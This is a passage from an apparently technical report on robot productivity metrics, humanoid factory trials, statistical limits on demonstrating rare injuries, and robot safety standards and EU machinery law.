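A linen robot that never drops a bag and never calls for help can still be too slow to use. Suppose each ten-minute trip includes 400 metres of corridor. At 1 metre per second, the driving takes 6 minutes 40 seconds, and the robot can finish its 40 trips in an eight-hour night with time left to charge. At half that speed, it would probably do well in a safety test, but each trip would take 16 minutes 40 seconds. It could make at most 28 trips a night, leaving the ward 12 bags short every morning.

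Someone would then ask the vendor to raise the robot's speed or let it get closer to people before it stops. Going back to 1 metre per second quadruples its kinetic energy. The hospital therefore needs a working rate as well as a success rate, and it should measure the working rate with the same speed limits and stopping distances as in the safety tests. Otherwise a vendor could demonstrate safety at one setting and productivity at another.

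### Measures of production

Cycle time is the time from the start of one task to the start of the next when nothing goes wrong. Mean time between failures (MTBF) is the robot's working time divided by its number of failures. Mean time to repair (MTTR) is the average time from a failure until the robot works again, including the wait for someone to arrive. Together they give availability, the share of planned time in which the robot can work:

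$$\text{availability} = \frac{\text{MTBF}}{\text{MTBF} + \text{MTTR}}$$

A robot that fails every ten hours and takes an hour to fix has an availability of 91%. A robot that fails every ten minutes and takes one minute to fix has the same availability, but it interrupts the staff 60 times as often.

Availability matters more on a production line than on a ward, because one stopped station can stop the others. If a line has 50 stations, each available 99% of the time, and no stock between them to absorb delays, the whole line can run only about 61% of the time.

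Factories often combine three shares into overall equipment effectiveness (OEE):

$$\text{OEE} = \text{availability} \times \text{performance} \times \text{quality}$$

Performance compares the robot's actual cycle time while it is running with an ideal cycle time, and quality is the share of attempts with a good result. Someone has to choose the ideal cycle time, and if the linen robot's maker chose 16 minutes 40 seconds, the robot would score 100% for performance despite being slow.

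Cost per good task is everything the operator spends in an hour divided by the number of good tasks completed in that hour.

### Throughput and cost in one example

Take a robot with a one-minute cycle that fails on 10% of attempts and loses three minutes each time. A hundred attempts take 100 minutes plus 30 minutes of lost time and produce 90 good tasks, or about 42 an hour. In general, with a cycle of $c$ minutes, a failure rate $f$ and $d$ minutes lost per failure, the number of good tasks an hour is

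$$G = \frac{60\,(1 - f)}{c + f d}$$

At 1% failures, $G$ is about 58. OEE rises from 69% to 96%.

A slower robot can complete as many tasks successfully as a faster one if it fails less often. In this example, the robot could take 84 seconds per cycle and still deliver 42 good tasks an hour if slowing down prevented nine out of ten failures, leaving a failure rate of 1%.

All costs and prices below are invented. The operator is paid only for the minutes spent helping, which assumes the operator has other robots to look after in between.

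| Item | Assumed price | Cents per good task, 10% failures | Cents per good task, 1% failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot and installation | $120,000 over 20,000 working hours | 14.4 | 10.4 |
| Energy | 0.75 kilowatts at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Wear | $2 an hour for parts and servicing | 4.8 | 3.5 |
| Operator time | $30 an hour, three minutes per failure | 16.7 | 1.5 |
| Damaged goods | A $10 item in one failure out of five | 22.2 | 2.0 |
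| Total | | 58.5 | 17.7 |

Cutting the failure rate from 10% to 1% raises output by 39% and lowers the cost per successful task by 70%, because most of the less reliable robot's cost comes from dealing with its failures.

Suppose a person costs $30 an hour and completes 60 good tasks in that time, or 50 cents per task. The less reliable robot costs more per good task than the person. The more reliable one costs about a third as much, and if it works 4,000 hours a year, it pays for itself in about 15 months. At a 10% failure rate, payback would take about 12 years, but the example assumes the robot lasts only five.

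These results depend heavily on how much of an operator's time the robot needs. If someone has to stand beside it all the time, even the robot with a 1% failure rate costs 68 cents per successful task, which is more than paying a person to do the job by hand.

The AAI scale's physical throughput is the inverse of the cost per good task. The two robots deliver about 1.7 and 5.7 good tasks per dollar. Chojecki asks evaluators to publish their prices and itemise the costs so that a buyer can substitute local wages. His list of costs omits the purchase price and damaged goods. Evaluators should include both, because leaving them out of the example would raise the results to 4.6 and 19 tasks per dollar.

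### Humanoids in factories

The Californian company Figure deployed its Figure 02 humanoid at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where it took sheet metal parts from racks and placed them on a fixture for welding. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the robot ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded 90,000 parts over 11 months.

The company also published its requirements: each three-part cycle had to take no more than 84 seconds, all three parts had to be in the right place in over 99% of cycles, and the goal was no human interventions. Figure doesn't say whether the robot met any of them. The totals work out at about 72 parts an hour, or one cycle every 150 seconds, but the 1,250 hours may include time spent waiting for the line, so this average doesn't prove that the robot was slow. Figure also says the forearm failed most often, but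 doesn't give the number of failures, so readers can't calculate the MTBF.

The Czech news report *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* (Centrum.cz) points out that carmakers publish almost no comparisons of humanoids with people, so outsiders can't tell whether 72 parts an hour is good. Agility's Digit is even harder to judge, because the 65,000 hours reported for its previous model can't be turned into a rate without a count of completed tasks.

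In a trial at a Siemens electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany, a wheeled humanoid from the British company Humanoid fetched and delivered containers for human operators. Siemens reports 60 container moves an hour, more than eight hours of uptime and an autonomous success rate above 90%.

The Next Web's *A humanoid robot passed an eight-hour factory shift at Siemens' Erlangen plant* (2026) describes the robot's uptime as over eight hours of autonomous work, but The Robot Report lists uptime separately from continuous autonomous operation, which it puts at more than 30 minutes. Uptime may mean only that the robot was switched on and able to work. AgriTechTomorrow's *Humanoid and Siemens Completed a Proof of Concept to Test Humanoid Robots* (2026) also gives separate overall and autonomous success rates, so people presumably helped with some moves.

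At this pace, the robot makes 30 moves in half an hour. If each move had a 90% chance of success, it would complete all 30 without a failure only about 4% of the time. Either its true success rate was well above 90%, or the continuous run included failures that the robot cleared or left behind. A reader could tell which from an intervention log.

Xiaomi had two humanoid robots fit wheel nuts at its car factory in Beijing. According to Futurism's *Xiaomi Now Using Humanoid Robots to Assemble Electric Cars*, the company's president told CNBC that they completed 90.2% of the work over three hours and kept up with the line, which produces a car every 76 seconds. He also described them as "more like the interns". If the 90.2% refers to cars, someone had to finish about 14 of the 142 cars produced in that time, or one every 13 minutes.

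Some of the newest results are much better, but for narrow jobs. *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports that PIABOT's G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours at an electronics manufacturer without an error. If the tasks were independent, the robot's success rate for that job on that day was at least 99.87%, with 95% confidence. The company supplied the figure and could choose which shift to publicise.

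The same article includes a human baseline, which is rare. On a line for seat-belt parts, a worker took about 18 seconds to tap a hole, and a G2 took as little as 12.9 seconds. The G2's figure is its best time, not its average, and the comparison leaves out stoppages.

Aitu, a Chinese company that makes robots for garment factories, reports 97% success at separating pieces of one type of fabric, but its general manager says the robots still can't run a whole production flow without people. The company forecasts that, at the current level of efficiency, a robot will pay for itself in about 18 months. Centrum.cz reports that no carmaker has publicly shown that a humanoid on its line has paid for itself.

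Homes are harder for robots than any of these factories. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that Figure's humanoids completed 56% of trials that involved tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes, compared with 9% for a model trained without the company's data on human behaviour. At the higher rate, a household would still have to finish nearly half the jobs.

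### Performance over long runs

Most laboratory tests reset the scene before each attempt. In production, a box left slightly crooked is still crooked when the next task starts. Tommoro Robotics's *Habilis-β* (2026) reports that models with high success rates in single trials can get worse quickly when they repeat a task, because small errors accumulate.

Tommoro ran a humanoid for an hour on a logistics job and recorded an intervention whenever the robot ran out of time on a task or an operator had to abort it.

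| Model | Good tasks in an hour | Success rate | Mean time between interventions | Interventions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habilis-β | 124 | 82.7% | 137 seconds | 26 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 19 | 19.6% | 46 seconds | 78 |

For both models, the number of interventions matches the number of failed attempts, so a person had to deal with every failure. Tommoro tested its own model against a competitor's, which is a reason for caution about the comparison. But few companies publish intervention counts, and Tommoro's shows that a robot doing 124 tasks an hour can still need a person nearby.

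Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the American company Physical Intelligence also measured throughput, the number of successful tasks per hour. They introduced $\pi^*_{0.6}$, a model that improves through practice on the robot, with people judging its attempts and sometimes correcting it. When it learned to fold T-shirts and shorts, the first round of practice raised its success rate above 90%. The second round mainly made it faster, so most of that round's benefit would not show up in success rates alone. Together, the two rounds raised throughput by 50%.

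Time limits also affect the success rate. The robot had 600 seconds to assemble, label and stack a cardboard box, and most failures happened because it ran out of time. A longer limit would have raised the success rate without any change to the robot. A factory that needs a box every five minutes should count any slower attempt as a failure.

The same model made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. These runs are good evidence of endurance. To judge whether the robot was worth having, a café would also need to know how many good cups it made, how many it spoiled and how many a barista would have made in the same time.

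### Purpose-built machines and general-purpose robots

Amazon's stowing robot has the most complete published record of these examples. It puts goods into fabric shelves with elastic bands across the front. Hudson, Hooks and colleagues (2025), in *Stow*, describe more than 500,000 stows in a working warehouse. Human observers checked the outcomes of 100,000 attempts:

| Outcome | Share of attempts |
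|---|---|
| Item stowed correctly | 85.9% |
| Robot kept hold of the item and returned it for another try | 9.3% |
| An item fell on the floor | 3.8% |
| Other fault, such as an item sticking out | 0.8% |
| Damage | 0.2% |

In March 2025, the robots stowed 224 items an hour, 92% of the 243 that people stowed on the same floor. They would rank below the Erlangen humanoid on success rate alone, but about two-thirds of their failures wasted only a cycle of 18 to 20 seconds, while every failure in the worked example wasted three minutes.

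The remaining failures are more expensive. At 224 good stows an hour, these percentages work out to about ten items on the floor every hour and one damaged item every hour and a half. Hudson and colleagues say that damage has to be very rare for the system to be commercially viable. They compare the robot with people on speed but not on damage.

The robot also depends on a person who checks each item, removes unsuitable ones such as liquids, and feeds three machines. The machines still stow 672 items for each hour of the feeder's work, not counting maintenance. The outcome table doesn't show how often someone had to clear a jam or restart a machine, which could change the economics considerably.

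Short tests can also mislead a buyer. When Amazon compared two versions of the planning software at one station, the robot averaged 308 items an hour with one and 326 with the other. Both rates are around 40% above the average for March.

Much of the robot's speed comes from specialised hardware. One mechanism opens the elastic bands while another grasps the next item. The gripper has small conveyor belts that push the item into place, and a thin metal plank moves other items aside. People are still better at rearranging the contents of a shelf, but the robot makes up for this by doing several steps at once.

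Siemens engineers tried a more general approach at the Erlangen factory. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes their setup, which used two standard arms and the general-purpose model $\pi_{0.5}$. The arms had to take a transparent bag of accessories from a pile and press it into a cardboard package so that the lid would close flat. The team collected 2,535 demonstrations, about ten hours' worth, and added lights and fixtures to make conditions more uniform.

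The final success rates "did not meet expectations". In 65% of failures, some of the bag's contents stayed on top of the product, and in 23% the robot picked up more than one bag. The fault percentages are consistent with 13 or 26 failures in each trial of 30 bags, which would mean a success rate of at most 57%. Evaluators also removed the bag after every attempt, successful or not. On a real line, someone would have to do this after every failure.

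The packaging trial shows that standard arms don't guarantee reliability when the software is general-purpose. It also weakens the claim that such software can move easily between jobs, because the team needed about two weeks on site, after earlier laboratory work, to prepare it for a single task.

General-purpose robots are easier to justify where no single job would keep a specialised machine busy. If the $120,000 robot in the worked example ran only 500 hours a year for five years, its purchase price alone would add 83 cents to the cost of each successful task at a 1% failure rate. A robot that could do eight such jobs would spread that price over 4,000 hours a year. Centrum.cz notes that most car factories were designed for people, and that converting them for conventional automation often costs more than the machines themselves. A humanoid could avoid that expense if it can switch jobs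 without weeks of new training.

### Productivity and injury risk

According to Centrum.cz, Figure's robot at BMW worked in an area prepared and guarded for its task. The 90,000 parts it handled show that it was useful there, but like Digit's hours behind barriers, they are weak evidence of safety around people.

A more reliable robot can reduce the risk to workers because it needs fewer repairs. The robot with a 10% failure rate needs help about 37 times in an eight-hour shift, and the one with a 1% failure rate about five times. Each repair may bring a worker within reach of the machine, and more than half of the robot-related deaths in Layne's study happened during maintenance. A productive robot can also take over hazardous work. Hudson and colleagues estimate that using their robot only for the top shelves would spare people from climbing step ladders and raise human stowing rates by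 4.5%.

Other changes raise output but increase the risk of injury. Suppose people walking past trigger 12 protective stops an hour, each lasting 20 seconds. The robot loses four minutes an hour, or about 7% of its output. A manager who lets people get closer before the robot stops can recover some of that output the same day, while the extra risk may not lead to an injury for years. OEE adds to the temptation because it counts a protective stop as lost time, just like a jam.

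A plant should therefore have its safety staff set the speed limits and stopping distances first, and only then calculate whether the robot pays for itself. If it doesn't, the plant can rearrange the aisle so that fewer people cross the robot's path, or give the robot a different job.

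## Showing that serious harm is rare

Safety staff can measure a robot's speed in an afternoon, but not how often it will seriously injure someone. If serious injuries are rare enough to accept, a trial will probably end without one. Staff then have to decide how strongly that result supports the claim that serious injuries are rare.

### What a clean record allows

Suppose serious injuries happen independently, at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, so the chance of getting through $T$ hours without one is $e^{-\lambda T}$. As with task success, the 95% bound is the rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time:

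$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

The AAI-4 gate for robots requires at least 500 hours without a major or critical incident. A robot that passes after 500 hours could still average one such incident every 167 hours, or 24 a year if it works 4,000 hours a year. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't show that.

Dangerous robots also have a good chance of passing. A robot that injures someone every 1,000 hours on average will complete 500 hours without injuring anyone 61% of the time. If its maker can restart the test after each failure, the robot will pass within three attempts 94% of the time.

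Chojecki asks evaluators to publish Poisson or bootstrap intervals for incident rates. When the record contains no incidents, the Poisson method gives the $3/T$ bound, but the bootstrap gives an interval from zero to zero because it only resamples the recorded data. Evaluators with no recorded incidents should therefore avoid the bootstrap.

Showing that the rate of serious injury is below one per million hours takes about three million hours of operation without one, which is 750 years of work for one robot or seven and a half years for a hundred robots. If one serious injury occurs, the total rises to about 4.7 million hours.

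### The case against relying on tests

Aircraft engineers have faced the same problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy, it would take about 1.14 million years on average to see the first failure. With 10,000 copies, it would take about 114 years.

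The two NASA researchers also asked whether engineers could save time by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. In an earlier experiment, removing six bugs had brought one program's chance of failure per input below 0.08%. If that trend continued, engineers would need to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years to appear.

Running the tests faster than real time helps only with slow systems. If a program receives one input a month in use, and engineers can test one every tenth of a second, the tests would take just 16 days. A robot's control loop takes in hundreds of readings a second, and physical events such as a cup falling can't be sped up.

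In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued that critical software often needs reliability near or beyond the limit of what engineers can achieve, and even more often beyond what they can demonstrate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, the international standard on functional safety, recommends statistical testing of software but accepts that showing ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

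*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the argument to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

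Crashes and minor injuries are common enough that a few million miles without any could show that a vehicle's rate is acceptably low. Similarly, a hospital can use a trial to measure how often its robot bumps into people, but not how often it breaks someone's bone, because that happens too rarely.

### Starting with prior evidence

These calculations leave out everything that engineers knew before the test. Bayesian inference lets engineers include that knowledge, but it normally requires a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Nobody can justify a prior in that much detail, and when the test produces few or no failures, arbitrary details of the prior can determine the result.

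Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference to get around this. An assessor makes a limited statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the car meets its design goal", and the method finds the least favourable prior that fits it. After $n$ miles without a death, the assessor's confidence that the death rate is within a required limit $p$ is at least

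$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the design goal, which must be stricter than $p$, and $\theta$ is the prior confidence that the car meets it. In the least favourable case, the car either only just meets its goal or is only just worse than the limit, because a clean record is least able to tell those two cars apart.

If a company is already 90% confident that its cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, it needs 69 million miles without a fatality to show that they are as safe as human drivers. If it is only 10% confident, it needs 476 million, far more than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

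We can apply the same formula to a robot. If the goal is one serious injury in 100 million hours and the limit is one in a million hours, the robot would need three million hours without a serious injury. Prior confidence of 90% that it meets the goal cuts this to about 750,000 hours, which a hundred robots could complete in under two years.

The argument depends on whether the 90% is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to be free of dangerous faults. The record isn't encouraging. Strigini warned in a 2025 workshop talk, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, that expensive analyses supporting claims of very improbable accidents are often wrong, even when no one is dishonest.

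The method also cannot support a claim stricter than the original design goal, however much incident-free driving is recorded. The least favourable prior depends on the question being asked. An assessor who takes the prior for testing whether the rate is below the limit and uses it to estimate the average rate can get an answer that is too optimistic.

A software update can require many more miles of driving, even if the new version is probably no worse than the old one. Suppose the old software has driven 69 million clean miles. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, the new version needs about 19 million more. At 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. Believing that the new version is probably no worse is weaker than having direct evidence that it meets the goal. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021)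 is stricter and counts test results only for the version that produced them.

The basic model treats each mile as independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) relaxes this assumption by letting the assessor state how likely it is that one run's result affects the next.

### Near misses, pooled fleets and staged hazards

Near misses are much more common than injuries, so a trial can count them. If one near miss in 300 led to a serious injury, a robot with 30 near misses in 500 hours would seriously injure someone about once every 5,000 hours. But estimating that ratio requires a record of actual injuries.

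The ratio must also stay constant. A software update might halve the near misses at doorways without affecting the fault that causes most serious injuries, such as a scanner that doesn't detect black trousers. Zhao and colleagues reject the similar shortcut of basing safety claims for cars on a decline in how often human drivers take over.

Pooling data from a whole fleet builds up hours much faster. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously when Kalra and Paddock wrote. Waymo, which grew out of that project, has now driven 220.6 million miles with no human driver, according to *The Safest Driver on the Road Isn't Human*, an article by the trade association NetChoice. That is still short of 275 million miles, and it comes from cars already in service. Pooled data can therefore support a decision to expand a fleet, but not the decision to deploy the first robot on a ward.

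Pooling also assumes that the robots, their software and their surroundings are alike. Suppose a maker reports a million hours without a serious injury, 950,000 in warehouses and 50,000 in hospitals. The pooled bound is one injury in about 333,000 hours, but the bound from the hospital hours alone is one in about 17,000.

Someone also has to record how many hours the robots operate. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the American road-safety institute IIHS, notes that US companies must report crashes involving automated vehicles but not the miles driven. Robot injury records similarly leave out operating hours.

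Stress testing saves time by staging dangerous situations instead of waiting for them. Suppose people step out in front of the linen robot twice every 100 hours. A hospital could stage this 3,000 times with a dummy, which would take about 50 hours at a minute each. If the robot never hit the dummy, the chance of a collision per encounter would be at most 0.1%, with 95% confidence, and the rate of such collisions at most

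$$0.02 \times 0.001 = 0.00002 \text{ per hour}$$

or one in 50,000 hours. Fifty clean hours of ordinary running would support only one in about 17. The bound holds if the dummy moves like a person and the hospital knows how often people step out, and it covers only this one hazard. A child lying on the floor is a different test, and somebody has to think of it.

### A separate safety function

Engineers can also limit what a learned policy can make the robot do, so that they don't have to show that it never issues a dangerous command. They do this with a safety function, a part of the machine whose failure would raise the risk of injury, which they build and assess separately from the task software. On the linen robot, a laser scanner could measure the distance to the nearest person, and if that distance got too short, a safety controller could cut power to the wheels and apply the brakes,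 whatever speed the policy commanded.

Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that engineers can analyse a system's reliability accurately only if they design it for that analysis, with few interacting parts that fail in simple ways. A scanner, a controller and a set of brakes can meet that condition, but a neural network with billions of parameters can't.

The machinery standard ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by performance level, from a to e. The required level depends on how badly the hazard could hurt someone, how often people are exposed to it and whether they could avoid it. Each level limits the rate of dangerous failures, meaning those that leave the function unable to protect anyone.

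| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour, below | Average years between failures at 4,000 hours a year, more than |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.0001 | 2.5 |
| b | 0.00001 | 25 |
| c | 0.000003 | 83 |
| d | 0.000001 | 250 |
| e | 0.0000001 | 2,500 |

Engineers calculate these rates from data on the components and how they are connected, so they don't need to run the robot for three million hours. A manufacturer can test thousands of identical relays, and a relay does much the same job in a robot as in a press.

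In a simplified example, a single channel of sensor, controller and switch fails dangerously once in 30 years of continuous running, or $3.8 \times 10^{-6}$ times an hour. That is too often for level d. The designer adds a second channel and an automatic test every 24 hours that finds any single failure. The rate at which both channels fail separately between tests is about

$$(3.8 \times 10^{-6})^2 \times 24 \approx 3.5 \times 10^{-10} \text{ per hour}$$

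But suppose 5% of failures have a cause that disables both channels at once, such as a voltage surge. These shared failures happen $1.9 \times 10^{-7}$ times an hour, over 500 times as often as independent failures of both channels. The function then reaches level d, and a third channel exposed to the same surge would hardly improve it.

The calculation is less reliable for systems that include software. Engineers can often assume that separate pieces of hardware fail independently, but Butler and Finelli warned that they can't assume this about separately written programs. A design error can also be present in every copy of a program from the first day. Safety standards deal with such errors mainly through rules for developing and checking the software, and following those rules doesn't produce a measured failure rate.

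A performance level doesn't measure how often the robot injures people. The scanner can fail in an empty corridor without hurting anyone, and the robot can drop a tray on someone's foot even when the scanner works perfectly.

### Limits on speed, force and pressure

When people work within a robot's reach, designers can limit how hard it hits them. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots, gives force and pressure limits for different parts of the body. The chest limit is 140 newtons if the robot traps the person against something and 280 newtons for a brief impact where they can move away.

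The specification also provides a simple model for turning a force limit into a speed limit. It treats the body as a mass on a spring:

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \frac{1}{\mu} = \frac{1}{m_{\text{person}}} + \frac{1}{m_{\text{robot}}}$$

For the chest, $m_{\text{person}}$ is 40 kilograms and the stiffness $k$ is 25,000 newtons per metre. An arm with an effective moving mass of 10 kilograms could hit the chest at up to 0.63 metres per second without exceeding the force limit of 280 newtons. For an 80-kilogram mobile robot, the maximum speed is 0.34 metres per second. At 1 metre per second, the same robot would hit with about 816 newtons, nearly three times the force limit.

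Pressure matters as well because a small contact area concentrates the force. A force of 140 newtons spread over 10 square centimetres produces a pressure of 14 newtons per square centimetre. On a corner of one square millimetre, the same force produces 14,000 newtons per square centimetre, which exceeds the limits for both brief and sustained contact, as these are in the hundreds. Designers therefore round off edges and add padding.

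The pressure limits come from tests that measured when healthy adults began to feel pain. A patient with fragile skin or brittle bones could be hurt at pressures well below those limits.

### Keeping a distance

Alternatively, the robot can stop before anyone reaches it. The distance it has to keep is

$$S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z$$

where $v_h$ is the person's speed, $v_r$ the robot's speed, $T_r$ the time the system takes to react, $T_s$ the time the robot takes to brake and $B$ its braking distance. $C$ allows for an arm or hand that reaches ahead of the detected body, and $Z$ for errors in measuring positions.

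Suppose the linen robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. The person walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second, the usual assumption when the system doesn't measure people's speed. The formula was developed for robot arms, but it gives a reasonable estimate for a mobile base. The values for $C$ and $Z$ are illustrative.

| Part of the distance, in metres | Robot at 1 m/s | Robot at 0.5 m/s |
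|---|---|---|
| Person's approach | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Robot's travel before braking | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Braking distance | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Reaching arm ($C$) | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Measurement errors ($Z$) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Total | 2.26 | 1.62 |

In a corridor 2.4 metres wide, the faster robot would have to stop nearly every time someone walked past. Halving its speed shortens the distance it must keep from people by only 28%, because most of that distance allows for the person's movement. The faster robot would need another 0.84 metres for a child running at 3 metres per second.

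Designers can combine the two methods. The linen robot could drive at 1 metre per second in an empty corridor and slow to 0.34 metres per second when someone comes close, which would keep an impact to the chest within the limit. If people were nearby for the whole trip, though, the robot would take nearly 20 minutes to cover its 400 metres of corridor instead of less than seven.

### Hazards these limits miss

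A robot can spill hot soup on someone when it brakes, even if it stays within every limit on force and speed. When it brakes at 2 metres per second squared, the surface of the soup tilts by about 11.5 degrees. In a bowl 16 centimetres wide, the soup rises about 1.6 centimetres at the front edge, not counting sloshing. The designer could fit a lid or make the robot brake more gently, but gentler braking increases the separation distance.

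A scalpel can cut with far less force than the limits for blunt contact allow. Limiting the arm's speed also can't stop a heavy box from crushing a foot after the robot releases the box. These hazards require a sheath, a tray with raised sides or a ban on carrying the object.

Robots that help people sit up or get dressed have to touch them. Lifting a 70-kilogram patient takes a total force of about 690 newtons, so the robot has to spread the load over a large area and avoid pulling on a weak shoulder. The limits in ISO/TS 15066 are for accidental contact, and a designer can't work out from them how to do this safely.

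A balancing robot needs power to stay upright, so its legs, sensors and balance software must all keep working until it reaches a safe state, and an assessor has to examine all of them. They are more numerous and complex than the few simple parts that Johnson and Butler recommend. Mint reports that an ISO panel expects to publish a standard on robot stability by mid-2028.

### Safety layers for learned policies

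A control barrier function can act as a filter between the policy and the motors, for example by tying the robot's maximum speed towards a person to the distance $d$ between them:

$$v \le \alpha\,(d - d_{\min})$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.5 per second and a minimum distance $d_{\min}$ of 0.5 metres, the robot may approach at up to 1 metre per second from 2.5 metres away and up to 0.5 metres per second from 1.5 metres away. The filter reduces faster commands to the limit and leaves slower ones unchanged. If the person stands still and the motors follow the commands exactly, an engineer can prove that the robot never comes closer than $d_{\min}$. The proof also assumes that $d$ is correct, so it does not apply if the sensor misses the person.

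Companies are now trying to give safety layers more information about the robot's surroundings. At a trade show in Chicago in 2026, the chip designer Nvidia announced a safety system for humanoids that interprets sensor data about hazards and stops the robot when conditions are unsafe. According to Business Report, Halos, Nvidia's framework for testing and monitoring robots, adds sensors outside the robot so that if one system misinterprets a situation, another can override it. Fort Robotics makes controllers that combine data from several sources to determine a person's position and pose. These descriptions come from the companies, and no published failure rates support them.

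Amit Goel of Nvidia told the Wall Street Journal that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" need to exchange information often. With more information about its surroundings, a robot can avoid unnecessary stops. But the more the two systems share, the more causes of failure they have in common. If both rely on the same camera and the same neural network to find people, neither will detect a nurse whom the network fails to recognise.

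A learned detector also brings back the problem of testing. Suppose the linen robot meets ten people an hour, and its safety function must fail less than once in a million hours. The detector must then miss fewer than one person in ten million. Showing that by testing would take about 30 million independent encounters without a miss, or three million hours at ten encounters an hour.

A designer can avoid this by using the learned detector only to add caution. A simple laser scanner enforces the minimum distance, and the detector can slow the robot further, for instance when it recognises a patient with a walking frame. If the detector fails, the robot still keeps the minimum distance. But if the detector is allowed to shorten that distance when it classifies an obstacle as a trolley, it becomes part of the safety function and has to meet the same failure rate.

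## What standards and law require, and when a change reopens approval

Standards and laws divide safety checks between the linen robot's maker, its installer and the hospital, depending on the kind of robot and where it runs. Without this division, the brakes might go unchecked because each party assumed that another had checked them.

### The risk assessment

Most robot safety rules build on the method in ISO 12100. The assessor first sets the machine's limits: what it is for, where it will run and how people might predictably misuse it. On a hospital ward, for example, a child may climb onto the robot's base, or a nurse may stack six bags on a tray meant for four. The assessor then lists the hazards, estimates each risk from its severity and probability, and decides which risks need reducing.

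The method also sets the order of remedies. The designer first tries to remove the hazard, for example by rounding off a sharp corner. If that isn't possible, the designer adds protection, such as a laser scanner. Warnings and training come last, for whatever risk remains. The assessor then repeats the process, because a new guard can create a new place to trap a hand.

### Which standard covers which robot

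ISO 10218, the standard for industrial arms, has one part for the maker and another for the integrator, the firm that adds a gripper, conveyor and fence to turn the arm into a working installation. The maker has to show, for example, that the arm's stopping functions work. The integrator has to assess the finished installation, because only the integrator knows whether the arm will carry cardboard or blades. ISO published new editions of both parts in 2025, and the second now includes the force and pressure limits from ISO/TS 15066.

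The British standards body BSI notes that neither part deals with the risks of a robot that moves around. A separate standard, ISO 3691-4, covers driverless industrial trucks, so anyone assessing a mobile manipulator in a factory has to combine standards written for different machines.

The relevant standard for service robots is ISO 13482. Its 2014 edition covers personal care robots, and ISO's draft revision extends it to service robots more generally. A hospital should check which edition a robot is certified to, and whether the certified use resembles carrying linen on a ward.

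Balancing robots have no finished safety standard of their own. Most existing robot standards are written for machines that are fixed in place or stable when standing still, according to the engineering organisation IEEE (2025). ISO is drafting ISO 25785-1 for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright, and in June 2026 its committee was reviewing a draft. Novanta, which is taking part in the drafting, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which fits the mid-2028 date reported in Mint.

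The standard, still unfinished, applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it would not cover a two-legged robot on an open ward. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction an operator controls throughout. ISO plans a second part on integration.

These standards cover a machine's safety in a stated use, and none assigns an autonomy level. A fenced arm that runs all night and an arm that needs a person beside it can both comply. The requirements reported so far for China's humanoid standards are mostly thresholds for particular functions, although the trade site Robot Today claims that those standards are different because they certify a robot's intelligence.

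### The maker and the installer in EU law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions' list of corrected dates.

Before selling a robot, the manufacturer has to assess its risks, write the technical documentation and carry out a conformity assessment to show that the robot meets the law's safety requirements. The manufacturer then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. For most robots, the manufacturer may do the conformity assessment itself, so a CE mark doesn't prove that an outside body has examined the machine.

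An arm that can't yet perform a specific application counts as "partly completed machinery". Its maker supplies assembly instructions and a declaration that the arm meets the relevant requirements. The firm that completes the machine takes on the manufacturer's duties for all of it. A hospital that bolted an arm to a wheeled base for its own use would also become a manufacturer. A machine that lacks only its intended application software still counts as machinery, so a seller can't avoid these duties by leaving the software out.

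Several of the European Union's requirements bear directly on the problems of stopping and supervising robots:

- A held object must not fall, even if the power fails. A suction gripper that loses its hold with the pump off would need a backup.
- An emergency stop must not create additional risks. A machine may go without one if it would not reduce the risk.
- A lost connection must not create a hazard, and designers must take account of the strain of monitoring that needs long concentration.
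- A machine must be stable enough not to fall during any action.

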